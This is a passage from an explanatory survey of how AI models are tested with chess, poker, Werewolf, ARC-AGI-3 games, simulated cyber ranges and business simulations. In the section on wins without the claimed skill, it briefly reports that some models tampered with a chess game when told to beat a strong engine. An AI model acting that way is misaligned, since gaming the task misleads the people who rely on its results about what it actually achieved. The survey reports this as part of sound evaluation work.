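The prompt probably matters too. ChessBench reports that Claude Opus made a legal move 8% of the time, but 73% of the time when the prompt listed the legal moves. The summary cites this as evidence that language models lack an adequate internal record of the board. However, every version of Claude Opus on the volunteer-run leaderboard made a legal move on at least 85% of first attempts. The leaderboard's prompt shows the board and the moves played but doesn't list the legal moves. The 8% figure therefore suggests a problem with how ChessBench asked for moves or read the replies, more than ignorance of the rules.

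More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5's rating rises from 103 with reasoning turned off to 523 at the low setting, but is 464 at medium, 378 at high and 501 at the highest. The differences among the four settings with reasoning on are little more than chance would produce. The share of its first attempts that were legal also fell slightly, from 98.0% at the low setting to 96.8% at the highest.

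The effect of forfeits on GPT-5.5's performance is unclear because the leaderboard doesn't publish how many there were. If a retry has the same 96.8% chance of success as the first attempt, the model would forfeit about 4% of 40-move games. If every retry failed, it would forfeit about 73%.

### A 2023 model that outplays newer ones

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023. The volunteer-run leaderboard rates it at 1643 after 118 games, above o3 and every setting of GPT-5.5. Its chat counterpart, gpt-3.5-turbo, is rated −500.

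The likely explanation is the format. The instruct model continues the user's text, while OpenAI trained the chat model to answer messages. A chess game in standard notation can be continued like any other text, and the internet contains millions of such records. The instruct model made a legal move on 99.6% of first attempts, compared with 47.8% for the chat model. If a retry succeeds equally often, the chat model would forfeit on 27% of its turns, and its average game would last fewer than four moves. Its rating is therefore a very poor measure of how well it judges a position.

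The two models may also have had different training data, so the ratings alone don't prove that format caused the difference. Still, a tester who had tried only the chat model would have concluded that OpenAI's models of that generation couldn't play chess. Harding and Sharadin count reliable success under one set of conditions as enough for capability, so the instruct model's record is good evidence that it can play chess, even if it would play badly in a chat window.

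### Random movers, amateur engines and puzzles

Some testers use much weaker opponents. *LLM Chess* (2025) had more than 50 models play against a program that picks legal moves at random. Many leading models struggled to finish their games or to win consistently. In the project's early trials, no model won a single game, and most draws came from reaching a 200-move limit. A random opponent is useful for testing whether a model can follow the rules and finish a game, but a model that always wins needs a stronger one. The project tests its best models against Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength, and uses Dragon's levels to set its rating scale. According to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, Elo ratings from different groups of players aren't comparable.

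*ChessArena* tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates a human amateur, and some lost to random play. The study appeared at a conference in July 2026, but its models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025. The volunteer-run leaderboard also rates those two below Maia-1100, which has a rating of 1628. It rates more than a dozen newer models above Maia-1100, including GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games. The study's result was probably right for the models it tested but is now out of date.

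In a chess puzzle, a model must find the best move in a single position. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions from games that a program generated, so a model can't have seen them in its training data. Each game began with six random moves to avoid familiar openings. The chess engine Stockfish then identified positions with a single best move that the player had missed. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles.

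Five human players, most with US Chess Federation ratings between 1700 and 2400, each tried 20 puzzles. The two best solved 75% and the weakest 40%. This baseline is only a rough guide, because a score of 15 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%. The players' puzzles were also slightly harder than the full set of 100, and AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them. Even so, the leading models of December 2025 did worse than all five players. Epoch AI released a revised version of the benchmark in October 2026, and its scores aren't exactly comparable.

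A model that does well on chess puzzles can still do badly in whole games. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an "adjusted Elo" of 1790 for solving half of 1,000 puzzles, while the volunteer-run leaderboard rates a later version of GPT-4o at −53. In the puzzles, GPT-4o proposed an illegal move 12.7% of the time, and each illegal move lost it only one puzzle. On the leaderboard, 16.5% of the later version's first attempts at a move were illegal. If its retries were illegal equally often, it would forfeit about two-thirds of its games by move 40.

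### Poker against other models

Game Arena added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026. The poker is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and each pair of models plays 20,000 hands. The models play every deal twice with the cards swapped, as the humans did against Claudico. Within each block of 100 hands, a model has access to the full history of earlier hands, including its opponent's cards, so it can adjust to an opponent that bluffs too often, for example.

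GPT-5.2 won the most, at 47 big blinds per 100 hands, and was ahead of every opponent. GPT-5 mini lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands. Both models raised with nearly all of their hands when they were first to act (98% for GPT-5 mini), so the difference in their results must come mainly from how they played later in the hand.

A model's average winnings don't show which opponents it can beat, and one very weak player can distort everyone's total. Each model played a ninth of its hands against GPT-5 mini, whose losses added about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the average opponent's result. Grok 4 finished third with a gain of 27 and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Gemini 3 Pro lost 65% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, even though it finished two places higher overall.

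### Poker against a near-perfect program

In a study published in March 2026, Provost and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same opponent, GTO Wizard AI. This program plays close to an equilibrium strategy, and in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Unlike Game Arena's harness, theirs listed the legal actions and gave the model no history from earlier hands.

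| Player | Result after correcting for luck (big blinds per 100 hands, 95% margin) | Uncorrected result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 6.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 7.3 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 | −44.7 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 3.4 | −63.1 |
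| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | −173.1 |

GPT-4, from 2023, lost twice as fast as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3 lost at about an eighth of GPT-4's rate. The three best models in the table are too close to rank. Two of them finished ahead of GTO Wizard AI in chips, but the AIVAT correction for luck removes that lead.

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused hands of one suit with hands of two suits about 2% of the time. GPT-4 made worse mistakes. It once read a board of three fives, a two and a six as five fives, and predicted a draw.

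GPT-5.3's loss rate is close to Slumbot's, though GTO Wizard AI may have changed since 2022. Matching Slumbot would be impressive for a model not built to play poker, but both players could still be easy to beat. Lisý and Bowling's local best response won more than 3 big blinds per hand from an earlier version of Slumbot, over fifteen times GTO Wizard AI's win rate against Slumbot.

An equilibrium opponent may not expose such weaknesses because it doesn't adapt, just as the rock-paper-scissors player who favoured rock broke even against opponents who chose at random. Poker has many similar situations. With a certain hand, calling and raising may earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent, but a careful player still mixes the two so that a raise doesn't reveal the hand. A model that always calls with that hand loses nothing by doing so against GTO Wizard AI, which follows the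 same strategy whatever the model has done before.

Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 re-raised before the shared cards appeared only when it held the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold to those raises. They call this a frequency mistake. Their benchmark measures only value mistakes, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, which lose chips even against an opponent who doesn't adapt. The loss of 16 big blinds is therefore a poor guide to how much GPT-5.3 would lose to a player who studied it.

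Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked in opposite orders in the two poker tests. In Game Arena, Grok 4 won 27 big blinds per 100 hands while Gemini lost 15. Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 lost about twice as fast as Gemini. Both differences are too large to be luck. The tests used different prompts and stack sizes, but playing style is a plausible explanation for the reversal. In Game Arena, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when an opponent opened with a raise, and Gemini 3 Pro re-raised 6% of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think Grok 4's aggression worked mainly against weaker players, and GTO Wizard AI doesn't have their weaknesses.

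### Werewolf and its equilibrium rating

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. The other six are villagers. During the day, the players talk and vote, and the villagers try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone from attack. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

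The original rules favoured the villagers too much. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts in 500 trial games, the villagers won 73% of the time. The Seer could announce its role at once and rely on the Doctor to protect it every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues barred the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and made several smaller changes, which lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%.

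A model's overall win rate depends on both its skill and its luck with roles and teammates. The equilibrium rating addresses this by treating the evaluation as a three-player game. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a role. The first two each want their model to have the higher win rate in that role, while the third wants the difference to be as large as possible, whichever model is ahead.

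Suppose model X wins 50% of its games as a werewolf and model Y wins 40%, while as ordinary villagers they win 57% and 56%. The third player would choose the werewolf role, because it separates the models better. An equilibrium of this three-way game assigns a probability to each combination of two models and a role. The method uses the equilibrium that spreads these probabilities as widely as possible, so that the result doesn't depend on one noisy role. A model's rating is its average advantage over the rival models in the roles this equilibrium selects.

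Strong models appear often in the equilibrium because the first two players have little reason to choose weak ones. The best model therefore mostly faces similarly strong rivals and has a rating near zero, while the others are below zero. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 0.10%, and GPT-5 mini is last with −6.78%. These gaps look small partly because one villager among six has a limited effect on the result.

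The ranking is based on 31,472 games. Over the full set, no three models formed a cycle in which each beat the next. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 games, they found about two such cycles on average, so a rock-paper-scissors pattern in a small tournament may just be noise.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 | 0.10% |
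| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 | – |

The model that was best at chess lost at poker, and Claude Opus 4.5 won at poker despite being one of the weakest at chess. Results from one game are therefore not enough to support a claim that a model is good at "strategic reasoning."

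### Wins without the claimed skill

A model can also win because its opponents fail to make valid moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition with 944 entries from 76 teams, where one of the games was Secret Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf. A few models made unusually many invalid moves, and the rankings partly rewarded players for surviving other players' errors. The same can happen in chess when a weak model forfeits, so testers should report wins by forfeit separately.

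Models can also win by cheating. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some models tampered with the game when told to beat a strong chess engine. This is harder in Game Arena because its models have no tools and can only reply with a move. Cheating is a bigger problem in long tasks where a model controls a computer.

The GAMEBoT benchmark scores intermediate steps as well as results. GAMEBoT argues that a win or loss doesn't reveal whether the reasoning behind it was sound. It therefore breaks each decision into smaller questions whose answers a program can calculate, and checks the model's answers against them. In chess, one such question might be whether the king is in check. This approach would have detected GPT-5.3's misread cards directly, while the chip count shows only that it lost.

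Intermediate scores work less well when a good player has reasons to hide what it knows. In Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how often models voted for the right suspects and how long models with special roles survived. Neither measure separated strong models from weak ones. Capable players often vote with the majority to avoid attention, even when they suspect someone else, and a Seer, one of the special roles, may help its team by getting killed.

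## Games the system has not seen before

A language model that plays chess well was probably trained on a great many chess games, so some of its wins may come from remembered moves. Those wins still show that it plays chess well, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn or reason in general. Random opening moves, like those in Epoch AI's puzzles, make recall harder, but the rules and common patterns of chess remain familiar, so a test of general learning needs a game with unfamiliar rules.

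Keeping test questions secret doesn't make them unfamiliar to a model if they resemble public ones. ARC Prize kept the official test puzzles private in its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers, it wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. This is the colour code used in ARC puzzles, but the prompt didn't mention the code or ARC. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation takes this as a sign that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, which leaves the model little to work out in the test. The foundation believes such training happened, by accident or on purpose,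 though the colour code proves only that the model knew the format.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 player sees

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which a language model receives as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model's prompt contains only the information that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how the software will use its reply. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

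The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry, and avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". The designers also tested whether each game was really new. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public games should not help much.

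Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%, although Alberto, a newsletter writer, claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

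### Scoring by the number of actions

If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the model took a, the model's score for that level is (h/a)². A model that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Time spent thinking doesn't count. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, for example, the fifth counts five times as much as the first.

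Suppose the median person needs 10 actions on each of five levels. A model finishes the first level in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%, even though it completed three of the five levels. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from a failure to learn.

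The test also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since the model would score less than 4% on that level by then. But a player must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on the second level cannot attempt the later ones.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten human players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores under that rule as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, the foundation changed the baseline to the median player and published new scores of 0.40% for Gemini, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.50% for Opus. The order of the models meant little with scores this low, and Opus moved from third place to first without any change to the model. An easier baseline can't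 explain why GPT-5.4's score fell, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the run itself.

### From 0.50% to 81.2% in nine months

The best score soon rose. Alberto reports that Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The newest figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small technology site, which reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 81.2% in results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. All these scores come from tests without the memory features that companies build for their own models.

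The rise may partly reflect practice on similar games, since hiding the test games only prevents a model from memorising their solutions. The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on lookalike games. ARC Prize credits the gain to better reasoning, but results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, suggest a narrower improvement. Opus 5 gained much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

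The low early scores may also have understated what models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games, cleared every level of all five, and humans no longer had an advantage in efficiency. Some of the gap between the two results must come from the hidden games being harder, and the text versions couldn't copy the spatial puzzles exactly. Still, the result suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty.

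### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra's 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which keeps only a model's own notes between moves. Its 99.9%, published the same day, came from the Provider Adapter, which also keeps private reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same hidden games with both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
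|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These games depend on memory, because a player who discovers what a key does on one move needs to remember it on the next. On the Standard harness, Astra had to recover the situation from its notes every turn. It wrote them in a dense shorthand that recorded where objects were, what each control did and the planned order of moves. More reasoning per turn probably helped it rebuild what the notes left out, which would explain why its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, Astra had much less to rebuild, and effort made little difference.

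The 35.2% with no reasoning effort doesn't fit this pattern. At that setting, Astra may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. The adapter would also have had little private reasoning to preserve, so the 96.7% may be due more to how the adapter handles long histories. ARC Prize reports no separate tests of the two features.

The 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind when it keeps its memory. With the adapter and maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The human testers also kept their thoughts between moves, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The 62.7% measures how well Astra performs when it has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

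A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a game. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC series, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepts general settings available to every customer if testers state the settings and the cost. Astra's adapter meets that standard, and it helped across the whole hidden set, so Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence of general skill than Duke's 97.1%.

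The later scores Faisal reports show the same gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. With adapters, these models are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them. The Standard harness still separates them, but it partly measures how well they keep notes.

### Games invented by a language model

Hidden games lose their value if they leak, and designing new ones by hand is slow. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the games instead. It produced 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, with code to run each one. The researchers removed games that crashed, never ended or failed other checks, which left 126. In one of these, players take turns claiming squares on a line. They cannot claim a square next to one already claimed,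 and play continues until someone cannot move.

For each game, the researchers trained an opponent by having it play against itself. The language models received the rules, the current position and the legal moves. The benchmark, called gg-bench, therefore tests whether a model can use new rules, while ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether it can discover them. Each model played 30 matches per game. Ordinary models won 7% to 10% of their matches, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet best at 9.5%. Models trained to reason at length won much more often, from 31% for o3-mini to 36% for o1. Even o1 lost most of its matches, although it had invented the games. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

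It is also unclear how high a perfect player would score. To show that the opponents were beatable, Verma and colleagues saved four versions of each opponent during training and played every pair six times. They kept a game only if one version won more than 80% of its matches against another, and they used the losing version as the opponent. Five wins out of six were enough, so if all four versions had been equally strong and no match had ended in a draw, at least one of the six pairs would still have passed by luck about 77% of the time. Some of the 126 games may therefore depend more on chance than the check suggests.

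The researchers also checked ten of the games by hand and found that the code matched the rules in all ten. That is reassuring, but with such a small sample, as many as a quarter of the games could still have mistakes.

### Familiar rules under other names

Testers can also disguise a game the model may know. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, used 35 games written in a formal language that spells out every rule. General game playing is a research field in which a program receives such rules only when play begins. The researchers asked the models to apply the rules rather than to win, and used software to check the answers.

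Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, gave the exact position 96% of the time after one move and 73% after five. Listing every legal move was harder, especially in chess, where it got the whole list right in only 15% of positions.

The researchers then replaced the names in the rules and repeated the five-move task. A word such as "capture" might become "term1", an unrelated noun such as "chair", or a random string. The logic of the games stayed the same, but exact answers became less common:

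| Model | Original names | "term1", "term2" | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 58% | 52% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 43% | 31% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 1% | 0.1% | 6% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS. The loss doesn't directly measure memorisation, because meaningful names help a reader keep track of the pieces even in a new game. Unrelated words caused the largest loss for all four models, perhaps because their ordinary meanings were misleading. The remaining correct answers can't have depended on familiar names, though a model might still recognise a game such as tic-tac-toe from the structure of its rules.

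One mistake is clearer evidence that models rely on prior knowledge. The rules of a farming game left out what happens to a player's old goods when the player buys a different kind. The Gemini models behaved as if the rules covered this, filling the gap with a guess that was reasonable for a farming game but wrong for this one.

### How new is a new video game?

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* presents an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that new games remain a hard test for AI systems. Programs that learn by trial and error may need millions of practice games and can fail when colours or positions change. Programs that search ahead need a fast simulation of the game, which most video games don't provide. They say language models play unfamiliar games surprisingly badly and succeed at famous ones with the help of software built for those games. Togelius and colleagues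 propose that a system should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation.

The article appeared before the July and September scores, and its claim about language models is now too broad. Astra learned dozens of hidden games, usually in fewer actions than the median person, without software built for any particular game. But ARC-AGI-3 games are small. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and nothing in a game changes until the player acts. ARC Prize notes that the games' fixed mechanics and goals don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

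There is less evidence from longer games. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's completion of a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The release date rules out memorised play of this game, but the result is a single run of a sequel, and the model could have read a great deal about the original. A fair test of the NYU standard would compare the model with people who had spent tens of hours learning a long game that isn't a variation on a known one.

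## Scenario tests: practice networks, simulated businesses and live contests

Most work that people might give an AI system takes longer than a seven-minute puzzle game, and scenario tests are meant to cover it. In computer security, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with capture-the-flag challenges, where players exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

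### Building a practice network

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model starts with network access and a standard set of security tools, and chooses its own commands.

When AISI built the range, no model could reach the goal, so scoring only on success would have given every model zero and shown no differences between them. The designers therefore laid out a route of 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so a model earns partial credit for how far it gets.

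An attempt ends once the model has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A run of that length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The limit affects the result, because the best models were still making progress when they reached it. For its shorter security tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens. This understates what models can do, but AISI accepts that because a fixed limit makes results comparable over time.

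Many scenarios also need other participants, such as the simulated customer at τ²-bench's airline desk. The Last Ones has no other participants, so nobody defends the network, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

### Results on The Last Ones

Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, and most of the improvement came from the three completed runs.

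A small gain in reliability can have a large effect on a long chain of steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, and a single failure ends the attempt. Raising that chance from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the model's chance of finishing all 32 steps, from 30% to 60%. This is only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. That result alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions were equally likely to finish, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

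With ten attempts per model, the outcome of one run changes the success rate by ten percentage points. AISI first reported two successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but reported three in a later post. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, the average runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to the end of The Last Ones. This left little room for the range to measure further progress.

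An unfinished run is hard to interpret because one obstacle can hide what the model would have done beyond it. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the scenario's ordinary office computers. AISI said this didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A model can also stall because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and AISI notes that you can't tell which from the record of steps alone.

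AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders or defensive software.

### A harder network with no planned route

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Zero Energy is much better protected than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in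 2026 would solve it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this simulation is probably at least that high. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

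AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the test the models took, since a better harness or a larger budget might have improved their results. However, a set-up mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login details, when AISI had meant them to break into outer machines first. The results are therefore not a floor for the harder task AISI intended. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

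Zero Energy also had no security team to respond to alarms, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well on simulated machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help.

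*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another evaluator, Irregular, reports a similar jump in average success on Irregular's own attack scenarios, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, neither model solved any in the top tier, which leaves room to measure further progress. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the challenges labelled hard (17%) than on the easy ones (14%). This could be chance, or the labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

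### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

A business scenario has a natural score, the money the system makes. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly for a long time. Backlund and Petersson designed it this way to isolate what they call long-term coherence, and found that performance often deteriorated as a run went on.

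Tracking money also reveals mistakes whose effects appear too late for a shorter test to catch. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that many evaluations end with a completed task or a single transaction, while a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards. Vending-Bench 2, a later version of Vending-Bench, covers a simulated year. In its Arena, several models run competing machines, so a model's profit depends on its rivals as well as its own skill, as winnings did in Game Arena's poker.

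The final balance doesn't show why a model failed. The model could have set bad prices, forgotten an order or misread a delivery date, and each mistake would need a different fix. *AutoVend* therefore measures several parts of the job separately.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, tried a similar test outside a simulation. A Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold some goods below cost. A simulation includes customers who bargain only if its designers think to add them.

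The shop was a single trial, though, and the staff of an AI company are unusual customers, so the shop's loss doesn't show how a model would do in an ordinary one. A simulation can be repeated with the same starting conditions, so it is better for comparing models, while a real shop can reveal what the simulation left out.

### Hacking contests as elicitation

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) argues that many earlier tests underestimated AI systems because testers did too little to draw out their abilities, since later researchers got much better results from the same models. It proposes letting many teams compete to get the highest score from AI on the same tasks. Palisade Research tried this by running AI tracks in two live hacking contests, "AI vs. Humans" and "Cyber Apocalypse", where AI teams competed against one another and against human teams.

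The first contest had 20 challenges in two areas, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. *CAI* (2025), which describes an AI system that took part, reports that the AI teams' scores had a higher median and varied less than the human teams' scores. This account comes from an entrant with an interest in the result. The human median is also a poor measure of how well the best people did, because an open contest can attract beginners as well as experts. And 20 separate puzzles don't test whether a system could carry out a long attack on a network.

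Contests have an advantage over practice networks because people attempt the same challenges at the same time, so testers don't need to estimate how hard the tasks are for humans. Failures in a contest are also more informative because many teams try different methods and have a reason to win. If they all fail, a poor prompt is a less likely explanation than it would be if a single laboratory couldn't get a model to solve the challenge.

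When a contest has many entrants, the winning team has probably been lucky as well as skilful, so it would tend to score lower if the contest were repeated. Its score also depends on the skill of the people who built the harness. The score shows what a capable group could achieve with the model, which is what someone worried about misuse needs to know, but an ordinary user wouldn't get the same result.

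### What a time horizon measures

A score of 16 steps or 59% means little without knowing the tasks, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, converts results into human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

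To estimate a horizon, testers give the model many tasks with known human times and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

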